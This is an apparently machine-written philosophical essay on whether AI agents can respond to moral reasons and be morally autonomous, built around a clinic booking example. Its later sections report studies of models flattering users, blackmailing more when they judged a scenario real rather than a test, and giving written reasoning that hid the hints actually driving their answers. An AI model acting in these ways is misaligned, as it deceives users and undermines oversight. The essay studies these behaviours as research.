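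These tests mostly don't measure whether a model notices moral considerations on its own, which is part of grasping them. Asking a model for the morally relevant features of a case gives it a big hint, because the question implies that there are some. Peter, who is committed to equality but bad at spotting sexism, might do quite well if somebody gave him a story and asked what was sexist about it, but he has trouble in ordinary life because nobody asks. Libert and colleagues didn't ask about morality, but their scenarios lead up to one decision with an obvious conflict in it, which is nearly as big a hint.

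Lazar accepts part of this point. He says that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already mostly decided what matters. His group has begun to use first-person video, which contains far more irrelevant detail, and has labelled 190 clips by hand. On an earlier video test, EgoNormia, models were far worse than people at judging what social norms required. Lazar's group thinks that many of EgoNormia's multiple-choice questions were ambiguous, but it has no human results of its own for comparison.

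The tests also provide little evidence about whether a model's verdicts depend on the reasons it gives. A better test would change one relevant fact and keep everything else the same. If the manager tells the model that every deaf patient now has a relay service that answers as quickly as other patients do, the model should drop its objection to the ring-round and be able to explain why. If it keeps objecting in the same words, its earlier explanation was probably something it had learned to say about deaf people and telephones.

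To test whether a model notices moral considerations, Lazar suggests giving it records of real work by AI agents in which something morally relevant is known to have happened, and seeing whether the model finds it. The clinic has months of such records. The manager could give them to a model and ask only whether the cancelled slots are filling quickly enough. They are, so the model could truthfully answer yes and say nothing more, or it could add that Mr Hale has never had one of those slots.

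## Responding to a moral consideration itself and not to a proxy

Suppose the model does add that Mr Hale has never had a cancelled slot. The manager still doesn't know why it mentioned him. It may have done so because he keeps losing out, or only because people who read such reports tend to like a line about accessibility. She can't find out by checking whether the model understands why his exclusion matters, because an agent can understand a moral consideration without acting on it, as the accountant does when she raids the pension fund.

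### The shopkeeper and Huckleberry Finn

Kant imagined a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else. Fair prices keep customers coming back, so the shopkeeper's own advantage is enough to explain his conduct. Kant points out that nobody can therefore infer from it that he acts on principles of honesty or out of love for his customers (translated in *Primary texts for Kantian ethics*).

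In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly argues that a shopkeeper who deals fairly for profit would be doing right by accident even if the profitable act were always the right one. His motive would therefore be a problem even if it never led him to cheat anyone. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a very good novel. The scandal that draws this reader to the book has nothing to do with what makes it good. If Arpaly is right, the clinic's agent could treat deaf patients fairly forever without responding to fairness, as long as the fair act was always the one that won approval.

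Velleman describes another of Kant's shopkeepers, who would prefer to shortchange his customers but gives them the right change solely because cheating is forbidden. Kant thought that this man's honesty had *moral worth*, meaning roughly that he deserves credit for it, because he is moved by the thought that honesty is right.

Huckleberry Finn has the opposite thought. In Mark Twain's novel he helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, although everyone he knows regards this as stealing from Jim's owner, and he agrees with them. He thinks it over and resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak and might as well give up on being good. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett reads him as merely soft-hearted. Arpaly prefers a reading on which Huck, as they travel together, keeps noticing how like himself Jim is. He begins to treat Jim as a friend,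 and even apologises to him, without ever concluding that Jim is his equal. What stops Huck from betraying Jim is then the fact that Jim is a person. That is also what makes the betrayal wrong, though Huck doesn't know it. (Arpaly's everyday version is a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness, and then loses sleep helping his classmates.)

The clinic's agent could text deaf patients first from any of these motives. It could be seeking approval, as Kant's honest trader seeks profit. It could be acting on its conclusion that texting them is right, like the man who would rather cheat but deals honestly. Or it could be responding to the fact that these patients are losing out, whatever it would say about morality if asked.

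### Caring about rightness, or about what makes an act right

Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, use *higher-order* motivation to mean concern for rightness itself and *first-order* motivation to mean concern for the facts that make an act right. Philosophers disagree about which of them gives an act moral worth, and each side accuses the other of praising people who do the right thing by luck.

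Tal and Tierney give the example of a professor who grants extensions during a pandemic because she cares about her students, though she believes she is doing wrong by breaking university policy. Defenders of higher-order motivation say she does right by accident. Barbara Herman pointed out that the same sort of kindness could lead someone to help an art thief carry a heavy painting. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, therefore requires both a concern for doing what is right and knowledge that this act is right. For Zoë Johnson King, it is enough that a person deliberately tries to do what she believes is right, even if she doesn't know that it is.

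Arpaly replies with the case of Ron, an extremist who believes that killing people is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. Ron would like to kill Tamara but doesn't, because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He is correct that he mustn't kill her, and he sincerely cares about rightness, but it is still luck that Tamara is alive. Sliwa could answer that Ron doesn't *know* that killing her is wrong, since his belief rests on a false theory. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the facts behind the belief matter after all. Michael Smith has a different objection to higher-order motivation. He argues that good people care directly about honesty, justice and their children's welfare, and that someone who cared about these only because they were right would be making a fetish of morality.

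A thought experiment in Arpaly's later *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways* separates the two motives. A clever teacher persuades two good people that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana de Dicto, who cares about doing right as such, starts doing it. Deirdre de Rey, who cares about things like people's welfare and freedom, keeps refusing and says that if refusing is wrong, she doesn't want to be right.

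Arpaly also argues that nobody can consistently give moral worth to both motives. If wanting to do right is enough, then a person who honestly tries to do right but has a false moral belief deserves no blame, just as Eve deserves none for giving Sasha poison she thought was vitamins. But factual mistakes cancel credit as well as blame. If Eve gives Sasha vitamins she thinks are poison, she deserves no credit for helping him. If moral mistakes work the same way, Huck deserves no credit for helping Jim, because he thinks helping him is wrong. Anyone who wants to praise Huck must then give up the idea that wanting to do right is enough. Tal and Tierney disagree, arguing that both motives can affect how much blame a wrongdoer deserves and that credit for right acts probably works the same way.

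This dispute is about credit, which is a separate question from autonomy. A morally autonomous agent governs her conduct by her own moral judgment, and Huck judges that he should turn Jim in. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* discusses some philosophers who hold that conduct can reveal what a person truly values even if she has never endorsed or noticed those values. Huck may well be a good boy for that reason, but he isn't in charge of his moral life, and on another day he might obey his "conscience" and turn Jim in. Ron does follow his own judgment, but he has based it on a fact that doesn't matter.

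Direct response therefore needs only the first-order motive, which Huck has. Autonomy needs both that motive and a judgment that agrees with it. The fact that Jim is a person should both stop the agent from betraying him and be her reason for thinking betrayal wrong. A general wish to do right is also useful, mainly because it makes people stop and think when they are unsure, but it carries a risk in machines. Developers could easily correct a model like Diana, but a stranger with a clever argument could corrupt it just as easily. A model like Deirdre would resist both the stranger and a developer who had noticed a real mistake in its values.

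### Responsiveness to reasons, and a way to test it

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. An agent must notice the morally relevant fact, take it as a reason, and be able to decide differently if the reasons were different. The first two are also parts of grasping a moral consideration. In Semler's example, someone dividing money between two people should change her decision if it turns out that one of them stole from the other, or that they would spend the money in very different ways.

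This last ability comes in degrees. Arpaly imagines Mary, who knows that by keeping a friend's book she is breaking a promise and causing distress. She keeps it anyway, because it is freezing outside and she wants to finish her novel. Mary cares enough about the promise to feel guilty, and she wouldn't betray a friend in anything serious, but she doesn't care enough to go to the post office. Most people respond to most moral considerations in roughly this way. A useful test should therefore measure how strongly a consideration motivates an agent, and against which competing motives.

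Véliz would object that an agent must "feel the pull" of a reason to respond to it. Semler answers that feeling often accompanies moral decisions but isn't needed for them. People decide even when they feel nothing in particular, or when their feelings pull equally in both directions. If we learned that feelings had played no part in someone's long series of careful, adaptable decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had been ignoring the reasons. Arpaly observes that "he cares about morality" can be true of a man who is asleep. Véliz could reply that the sleeper will feel something when he wakes up, so his case doesn't show that a being with no feelings at all could care. But the clinic's manager can test whether reasons change her agent's decisions without first settling that question.

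#### Changing one thing at a time

The agent now texts deaf patients before it calls anyone else. To find out why, the manager can change the moral fact while keeping the proxies the same, then change the proxies while keeping the moral fact the same.

| What the manager changes | What she keeps the same | If the exclusion moves the agent | If approval or the handbook moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
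| Deaf patients get a relay service and now answer as fast as anyone | The handbook's line about texting them first, and her praise for doing so | It questions the head start, or ends it | It goes on texting them first |
| Night nurses join the list and sleep through every call | Nobody has written a rule about them, praised anything or complained | It looks for another way to reach them | It goes on ringing them |
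| She deletes the handbook's line and tells the agent that nobody will review its work this month | Deaf patients still can't hear the phone | It goes on texting them first | It drifts back to ringing everyone at once |

For the last change, the manager would learn little if she simply announced that she disliked the texts and the agent stopped sending them. A reasonable colleague might also stop, assuming she knew something about the patients. She could instead tell the agent that nobody will review its work. That gives it no information about the patients, so it shouldn't affect how the agent treats them.

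There may also be proxies she hasn't thought of. The agent might react to the word "deaf" in a patient's record, so she should try records that mention only sign language, or a long run of unanswered calls. A subtler proxy is the role the agent plays. In another of Arpaly's examples, Madame Bovary sews clothes for the poor after her first affair collapses and forgets about orphans when the next lover arrives, because she loves the romance of being good. Developers train language models to play a kind and thoughtful assistant, so a model might respond to what such a character would do. The manager could test this by giving the agent a gruffer role, such as a scheduling clerk with no time for pleasantries, and seeing whether Mr Hale still gets his text.

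No series of tests can exclude every possible proxy, but each test can exclude a particular rival explanation. Machines are also easier to test than people in one respect, because the manager can run the same Monday morning a thousand times with one line changed, which nobody can do with a shopkeeper. However, the agent might recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

### Whether a machine can act for the right reasons

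Purves, Jenkins and Strawser gave a second argument against autonomous weapons, besides the one about codifying morality. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, summarises it as the claim that deploying these weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as well as people do, because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser ask readers to consider a racist soldier who enlists in order to kill people he hates, but who shoots only those whom the laws of war allow him to shoot. Most people would be troubled by sending him, even though he shoots the same people a decent soldier would. They think a weapon, which has no hatred, is more like a sociopath who is completely unmoved by his victims' humanity. They don't conclude that armies must never use such weapons, since a large enough reduction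 in mistakes might outweigh the objection.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either, so it may be better to send a machine that can't act for a wrong reason than a person who might. Simpson also calls the argument unsound. But someone could accept the 2022 paper's reply and still deny that machines act for moral reasons, since a landmine can't act for wrong reasons either.

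Their claim that matters most for moral autonomy is that machines can't act for reasons at all. They consider several accounts of what it is to take something as a reason, such as having a suitable belief and desire, or having a fact stand out as one thinks about what to do, and say that no machine could meet any of them. Semler disagrees, arguing that a machine without consciousness can have beliefs and desires. If so, a machine that believes that helping a stranger is right, and wants to do what is right, acts for a moral reason when it helps. This machine has the same motive as the shopkeeper who obeys a prohibition, so the example won't satisfy anyone who sides with Huck, but it is easy to repair by supposing instead that the machine believes the stranger is lost and wants people not to be lost.

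The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds that a useful military robot would have to tell combatants from bystanders and respond properly when people blamed it, which would make it far more flexible than a landmine. But blame is also a proxy, and a robot that spared bystanders only to avoid blame would be like the shopkeeper who is honest because honesty is good for business.

#### Graff on motivating reasons

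A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone actually did something. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues that two families of accounts of such reasons both fail to fit "black-box" models, whose inner workings people can't readily interpret. On causal or dispositional accounts, a motivating reason depends on a state that produces the action or disposes the agent towards it. Graff objects that it is unclear how such a state in a black-box model could amount to taking something to count in favour of an action. On interpretative accounts, giving someone's reason means showing what made the decision seem good from her point of view. Whoever gives the reason must be able to accurately answer further questions about why it mattered to her, and must assume that she has recognisable concerns.

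Doreen walked to the daughter's shop because she wanted Mr Hale to hear about the slot. We can also ask why that mattered to her and get a sensible answer. Graff seems right about programs like one that scores loan applications and gives great weight to postcodes. Software can reveal the weight, but it makes no sense to ask why it matters to the program that an applicant lives in Hull.

Language models are harder to classify. They produce an answer each time someone asks "why?", and the answers mention familiar human concerns. But Graff requires accurate answers, so a model qualifies only if its explanations match what produced its behaviour. If the agent passed every row of the manager's test and also weighed the exclusion sensibly against leaving a slot empty, a defender of dispositional accounts could reasonably ask what else taking the exclusion as a reason would involve.

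In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend explanations that appeal to a system's own reasons. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well. Working well is some evidence that a system's outputs depend on relevant facts, but it can't show which facts. Kant's shopkeeper also serves his customers well, but he charges them fairly because it is good for his business.

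### The argument from optimisation

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no language model trained on human feedback can be governed by norms, moral or otherwise. Consciousness plays no part in the argument, which concerns how these systems work:

1. A system that norms govern must treat some boundaries as absolute, not as costs to set against benefits.
2. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one of them, even if going on would score higher.
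3. An optimising system converts everything it values into a single score and always seeks the highest.
4. So it has no absolute boundaries, and it never really stops, because a refusal is only the option that happens to score best.
5. Training on human feedback produces an optimising system.

Suppose that accuracy adds 100 points to a system's score and pleasing the user normally adds 10. Sarma says that the system will sacrifice accuracy as soon as doing so earns 101 points for pleasing the user. In the same way, a prompt that tricks a model into giving dangerous advice changes the situation so that complying scores higher than refusing, rather than breaking through a boundary. Penalising bad answers more heavily wouldn't help, because a large enough gain could still outweigh the penalty.

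Sarma also argues that a system's ability to stop must work without inference and come from outside the process it interrupts, as pain makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove. If the system had to infer that its reasoning had gone wrong, it would be relying on the reasoning it doubted. A separate monitor could check that reasoning, but the monitor would need checking too. Sarma concludes that larger models will only imitate norm-governed conduct more convincingly.

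The weak point is the inference from how developers trained a model to what the model does now. When the clinic's agent decides whom to contact, it typically doesn't consult a reward. It goes through whatever internal steps training produced. Some of those steps may predict what will please people, while others may depend on whether a patient can hear the phone. A medical student spends years working for marks that add together her accuracy and her bedside manner, but it doesn't follow that, as a doctor, she will accept a wrong diagnosis as long as she is charming enough.

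Sarma anticipates the objection that evolution "optimised" people too, and replies that natural selection produced mechanisms that follow their own logic and don't track reproductive success from moment to moment. This is true; couples adopt and love children who carry none of their genes. But an earlier process of selection also produced the mechanisms in a trained network, so Sarma needs to explain why the same reply doesn't apply to it. Upbringing raises the same issue. Parents praise a small child for sharing long before she can see the point of it. Years later she may share because her friend is hungry, or because she still wants the praise. People who want to know which look at what she does when nobody is there to praise her.

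Training history is still relevant evidence. Developers adjust every parameter in a network towards the reward, millions of times, with more precise control than evolution or any parent has. A model may therefore fit its proxy more closely than a child fits hers. This is a good reason to test whether models respond to approval, and to expect that they do to some extent, but it doesn't show before testing that they respond to nothing else.

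The demand for absolute boundaries is also too strong, because someone can respond directly to a moral consideration without treating it as absolute. Doreen cares about Mr Hale's turn, but she would give his slot to someone who needed it to avoid going blind. Sarma's picture resembles McDowell's virtuous person, for whom opposing considerations don't count as reasons at all. Few adults are like that. Most would lie if enough depended on it, and their honesty is still a response to other people's claim on the truth.

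Finally, Sarma holds that observation can show that the inner alarm is absent but never that it is present. Sarma treats a person's failure to stop as a violation by someone who could have stopped, but takes the same failure in a model as confirmation that it never could. If good conduct can never be evidence that a machine has the alarm, bad conduct can't be strong evidence that it lacks one, and the conclusion depends entirely on the disputed claim about training.

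### What moves language models

#### Approval

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sarma cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which models trained on human feedback agreed with users' false statements, and the problem has continued in later models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. The company later explained that it had added a new proxy to the training, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

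Cheng, Yu and colleagues, in *ELEPHANT* (2025), ran something close to the reverse half of the manager's test. They gave eleven models accounts of the same moral conflicts from each party's side. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told whichever party was asking that they weren't in the wrong. Some of these reversals may be excusable, since people can shade the facts in their own favour, but the figure seems too high for this to be the full explanation. In the remaining cases the models didn't simply side with whoever was asking, so their answers evidently don't depend only on winning approval.

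A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it believes it is being watched. In the blackmail experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and sometimes that it was probably a test. It blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it called the situation real, and in about 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it called it a test. The researchers didn't control which conclusion the model wrote, so something else about those runs could have caused part of the difference. If the model had reasoned that blackmail in a test harms nobody, one would expect more blackmail in the supposed tests.

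#### Internal representations

Researchers can also look inside a model at its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. Certain patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable concepts or traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found such patterns for malice, sycophancy and making things up in two small open models. Adding the sycophancy pattern to a model's activations as it wrote made its answers more flattering. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports similar interventions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening a pattern associated with desperation made an early version of the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario, and strengthening one associated with calm made blackmail less likely.

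These experiments count against Sarma's claim that a model may represent a norm internally without that representation being able to govern its conduct, since altering some representations clearly changes what a model does. But flattery and desperation aren't moral considerations. To learn whether the clinic's agent responds to Mr Hale's exclusion itself, a researcher would have to find the pattern that represents his exclusion, suppress it while leaving any representation of approval intact, and see whether he still gets a text. Even then the result would need careful interpretation, because suppressing the pattern might simply remove the agent's information that he can't hear the phone.

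#### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't always show the manager the agent's motive. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to test questions, for instance by mentioning what a professor supposedly thought, and picked out the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the rest, the written reasoning supported the hinted answer with considerations that hadn't led the model to that answer without the hint.

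This weakens any reply to Graff that relies on how fluently models explain themselves. People invent reasons for their choices too, so a false explanation doesn't prove that there was no motivating reason. But because models' explanations can be false, the agent's moving paragraph about fairness is poor evidence of one. Most of the models in these studies are from 2025, and later ones may be more candid or less.

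Conduct is better evidence, but it needs the right comparison. In the test by Libert and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost entirely stopped recommending the expensive plan to the elderly customer once it would cost half her pension. The model's behaviour changed with the moral fact, as the manager's test requires. But the likely reaction of anyone reading the transcript changed too, since few people would approve of a machine that persuaded a pensioner to buy such a plan. To separate the effect of the moral fact from that of expected approval, researchers would have to keep approval constant, perhaps by having the company praise every sale equally and telling the model that nobody would ever read the conversation.

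## Whether borrowed judgment and designed values rule out autonomy

An agent could respond directly to moral considerations and still have taken all its moral views from someone else. If the clinic's booking agent texts deaf patients because they are losing out, its developers are probably a large part of the reason it responds to that fact. Moral autonomy requires judgment of one's *own*, so it matters whose judgment the agent is using. Philosophers have discussed this problem for people who take moral claims on trust and, separately, for people whose values someone has secretly replaced.

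### Taking someone's word for it

Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. She asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy and reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without thinking about it further herself. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't if she had asked about income tax. Eleanor is practising *moral deference*, which means accepting a moral claim because someone else holds it, without having your own view about the reasons. Philosophers who object to this, called pessimists, still accept asking for advice and then thinking it over, as well as small children taking their parents' word.

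Robert Paul Wolff connected borrowed judgment with autonomy in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). In a passage reproduced in Freethought Blogs' *Sunday Sermon* (2016), he allows that an autonomous person may do what somebody tells him, but not because he was told to. He can learn about morality as a mathematician learns from a colleague, by following an argument he hadn't thought of and seeing that it works, but not as people learn from an explorer, whose reports of distant places they have to believe. A Pomona College course page gives the example of a stop sign, where Wolff thinks drivers should stop because it is dangerous not to, rather than because the state says so. Wolff would not have objected if Eleanor's friend had described how farmers keep pigs and Eleanor had found this convincing.

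Pessimists disagree about what is wrong with deference. Hills thinks Eleanor has passed up a chance at moral understanding. She may now know that eating meat is wrong but have no idea what to think about eggs. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) reports two other objections. Robert Howell argues that beliefs people acquire by deference don't fit their character, and Andreas Mogensen argues that such beliefs are inauthentic because they don't express the person's own moral sensibility. Sarah McGrath and Sliwa think the difficulty is knowing whom to trust, and see nothing wrong with deference as such. Eleanor can tell whether her dentist is any good by whether her tooth stops hurting, but she has no comparable check on her friend.

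Removing one of these faults can leave the others in place. If everyone agreed that the friend never made moral mistakes, Eleanor could trust her completely but would still have nothing to say about eggs. The complaint about authenticity is less clear. If Eleanor is so soft-hearted that seeing a dead hedgehog upsets her, her friend's verdict suits her character better than her old diet did. Mogensen could answer that the belief still doesn't express her soft-heartedness, because it came from the friend. That seems right, and it means that authenticity depends on how she came to hold the belief as well as on whether it suits her.

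Not all deference looks bad. Peter, who is committed to equality but poor at spotting sexism, has good reason to take a woman's word that a remark was sexist. His own commitment led him to ask, and he has grounds for thinking she sees such things better than he does. Colin, the receptionist with the excellent handbook, might have similar grounds for trusting its author, but he defers on everything, while Peter defers on one subject. Covaci (2019) argues that repeated deference is bad to the extent that it replaces a person's own practical deliberation, which she then neither uses nor develops. Knutzen (2021), in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, similarly defends a moderate pessimism, on which there are real reasons against deferring but other reasons can outweigh them. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, doubts that moral testimony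 raises any special puzzle. Even so, most people would probably agree that someone who deferred on every moral question wouldn't be governing herself.

### The Moral Decision Machine

Gudmunsen imagines a machine that does this. The *Moral Decision Machine* has an enormous database of detailed records of situations in which people made moral decisions. It finds a past situation that matches its present one in every relevant respect and does what the person did. If things change significantly, it searches again. In Gudmunsen's example, it is two in the morning, a man is holding one hostage in a building with three entrances, and the media are interested. The machine finds a record of a negotiator who faced the same circumstances and copies what he did, including the explanations he gave his colleagues.

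Gudmunsen argues that this machine responds to moral reasons as adequately as people do. Two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some ordinary fact, so a machine that matches all the relevant facts will match the moral reasons too. It will repeat the mistakes of the people it copies, but people make those mistakes anyway. It might also behave erratically. If the hostage-taker refuses to surrender, the machine's next search could turn up a negotiator who wants to storm the building at once. Gudmunsen accepts that switching from caution to aggression would look strange, but doesn't think it would make the machine morally incompetent. Since nobody had to write down any moral principles, he regards the machine as a counterexample to the argument that machines can't respond to moral reasons because morality can't be codified.

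No two nights are identical, so the machine has to ignore irrelevant differences, such as the colour of the hostage-taker's shoes, but not relevant ones, such as the fact that he has a sick child. Gudmunsen says that somebody would have to adjust the margin of error until most people agreed that it allowed for all the morally relevant differences. But anyone who could do this for every situation would already have the sensitivity to what matters that McDowell attributes to a virtuous person. The machine would then rely on its builders' judgment as well as the negotiator's, unless it supplied this sensitivity itself, in which case it would be doing much more than copying.

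Another difficulty is that the negotiator may have kept everyone alive only because he wanted a promotion. Gudmunsen says that the machine acts for the same reasons as the person it copies, so in this case it would be like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only because it is good for business. Because moral reasons depend on ordinary facts, the relevant information must be somewhere in the record, but that doesn't guarantee that either the man or the machine acted on it. Gudmunsen also says at one point that the machine may be unable to identify or understand the reasons it acts for, and later that it has moral understanding because it responds to them adequately. The earlier remark seems closer to the truth. So the machine may behave as well as people do, but that isn't enough to count as responding to moral considerations in the way that autonomy requires.

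Gudmunsen also claims that the machine isn't autonomous, because it defers to people. He thinks this deference is harmless by most of the pessimists' standards. In his view the machine loses no understanding, and it has every reason to trust people, since it is "morally blind" and they are not. The remaining problem is that its actions don't come from its own capacities or values. The machine can still defer even if, as Gudmunsen says, the database belongs to it as much as a brain belongs to a person. A woman who has memorised everything her guru ever said still defers to him, and like the machine, she has no way of finding out that her source was wrong about something. If most of the negotiators in the machine's records took fewer risks for foreign hostages, it would do the same, and it could never come to see this as a fault. That is a good reason to deny that it is autonomous, and a better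 one than the fact that it learned from people.

#### Whether language models look things up

Gudmunsen suspects that many existing systems defer too, including those trained with feedback and perhaps language models, which he treats as a borderline case. He also describes language models as trawling through large databases to find matches, but a trained model has no library of text to search, only the numbers that training adjusted. It can recite some passages it memorised, but models have also given good reasons about new, unpublished stories. The clinic's agent would be more like the Moral Decision Machine if its developers connected it to the clinic's old records and told it to do whatever the receptionists used to do.

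Generalising isn't enough for autonomy, though. A man brought up by a strict aunt may know what she would have said about online dating, which didn't exist in her day. If he lives by such predictions, he is still deferring to her, even about things she never considered. A language model could likewise defer to humanity in general, by predicting what people would say about a case and then saying it. Training that rewards answers people approve of gives models an incentive to do this.

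The nephew would show some judgment of his own if he noticed that his aunt, who always insisted on kindness to guests, had been rude to the ones with foreign accents, and concluded that she was wrong by her own standards. Researchers could look for the same thing in a model by training it only on text from before 1750, when few writers condemned slavery outright, and testing whether it could conclude that slavery was wrong from what writers of the period said about cruelty and liberty. If the model reached that conclusion only after heavy prompting, the evidence would be weak. But if it raised the matter unprompted and kept giving the same answer when people quoted the authorities of the time, it would be hard to call this deference.

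Gudmunsen's point about feedback is also weaker than it looks. He says that a system trained by supervisors accepts moral reasons purely because of what the supervisors rewarded. Those rewards may be how it acquired its views, but children acquire many of theirs in much the same way, and by twenty most can defend them or have dropped some. Whether an agent is still deferring depends on what it can now do with its views, especially whether it could discover that one was mistaken.

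### Designed agents and manipulated people

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä suppose for the sake of argument that engineers will one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their own values. They argue that even these wouldn't be autonomous, because of how the robots acquired those capacities.

They rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought carefully about how to live and prefers a life with more in it than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and wipe out any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much, and when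 she reflects on her new life she thoroughly approves. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, though nothing in their present psychology distinguishes them. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots:

1. Whether an agent is autonomous depends partly on how it came by its values.
2. If an agent didn't arrange to have a value and can't shed it, the value isn't authentically its own.
3. Engineers give a robot its basic values, and the robot can't shed them.
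4. Therefore the robot isn't autonomous with regard to anything it does because of those values.

They don't think learning makes a difference, because a robot needs some objective, such as a reward to maximise, before it will do anything, including learn. They contrast robots with a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing people, he grows uneasy, gives up nearly everything he used to believe, and becomes a peace activist.

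The claim about robots is only partly true of language models. The reward used to train a model need not be one of its values. But a model does seem unable to shed its values, because it can't change its own weights.

People also have values they can't shed. Most parents never arranged to care about their children and couldn't stop if they tried. Hakli and Mäkelä say that a value can be compelled even if no agent is responsible for it, so by their standard evolution has compelled parents to love their children. If that makes the love inauthentic, hardly anyone is autonomous about what matters most to them.

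#### Plum, Ernie and ordinary children

Beth's case also differs from a robot's because the brainwashers destroyed values she already had, whereas building a robot destroys none. Two other thought experiments are closer to the robot's case. In one by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the start of his life so that he often reasons selfishly. As an adult, he weighs his reasons and decides to kill White. No irresistible urge makes him do it, and he can generally restrain himself for moral reasons, but given his programming and circumstances, he was bound to decide as he did. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't morally responsible, and that it can't matter whether the scientists intervened forty years earlier or a few seconds before. In the other, Mele imagines that Diana, who can predict everything, assembles a fertilised egg from atoms so that it will grow into a man called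 Ernie. Thirty years later, after sensible deliberation, Ernie does what she created him to do.

Chomanski's case of artificial servants is closer to what a company might do. Engineers build artificial people who find their deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs. The servants may be able to reflect on their desires, but they will almost certainly choose the same career every time. Chomanski calls this manipulative because the engineers have decided how the servants will live.

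The usual reply is that parents and genes also give people values they didn't choose. Behdadi and Munthe point out that a condition that excludes machines because somebody designed them will have trouble including human beings. Compatibilists, who think people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, disagree about how much the origin of a person's values matters. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson hold that only what a person is like now matters, which commits them to saying that Beth is autonomous. John Martin Fischer accepts that brainwashed adults aren't responsible, but thinks that Plum is, because Plum never had another way of reasoning for the scientists to replace.

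Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the problem is the *kind* of cause. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they repeat the charge that a robot's history would deprive it of autonomy even if it had every capacity a moral agent needs. Gudmunsen sides with them but finds their answer about causes inadequate, because Fischer already agrees that some kinds of cause are worse than others. Someone who wants to exclude Plum has to explain what makes his history worse than an ordinary childhood.

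#### The causal-source condition

Gudmunsen's explanation uses Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of the *causal source* of an action, which is the earlier cause that has the strongest and most reliable connection to it. If a woman decides to go home and goes, her decision is normally the source. She would still have gone home if the weather had been worse or the bus late, and she wouldn't have gone if she had decided to stay. But if a kidnapper was determined to take her home whatever she decided, the kidnapper is the source. Gudmunsen holds that an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if the causal source is *another agent's* action. He restricts the condition to agents because other causes don't seem to take away responsibility. A pothole may be the strongest cause of a crash, but the distracted driver is still to blame.

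Diana is the causal source of what Ernie does, so he isn't autonomous. Ordinary parents aren't the causal source of what their child does, because deciding to have a baby doesn't reliably lead to any particular action by the child thirty years later. Chance, evolution and the child's own reasoning also affect what the child does. Parents who indoctrinate a child from birth may be the causal source of the child's actions. Gudmunsen thinks every existing machine lacks autonomy by this standard, including all those that developers produce by the usual methods of machine learning.

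Gudmunsen doesn't think that design must always rule out autonomy. Developers could leave an agent's values to chance. But drawing them from a list wouldn't be enough, since somebody has to write the list, and values drawn without that restriction probably wouldn't add up to a coherent agent. A developer also couldn't just set out to build something autonomous, because she would have chosen every part it used to think. Gudmunsen sees the most hope in artificial evolution, in which agents would develop under pressures like those that produced human beings, and developers would take care not to steer the result.

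Gudmunsen's condition does separate Diana from ordinary parents, but it also separates two women who think alike. In one case, a dean has Beth brainwashed into new values. In another, which Mele also imagines, her values change because she passes through an electrical field. Gudmunsen accepts that only the Beth in the second case is autonomous, although both have exactly the same thoughts and would make exactly the same decisions. It is hard to believe that only one of them governs herself. People's intuitions about the first case may have more to do with blame, since they can hold the dean responsible but not an electrical field.

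Bad engineering also makes a model more likely to meet Gudmunsen's condition, because it gives developers less control over what the model does. In April 2025, for example, GPT-4o flattered people even though OpenAI didn't want it to. But a model that flatters people because its training went wrong is no more in charge of itself than one whose developers wanted flattery.

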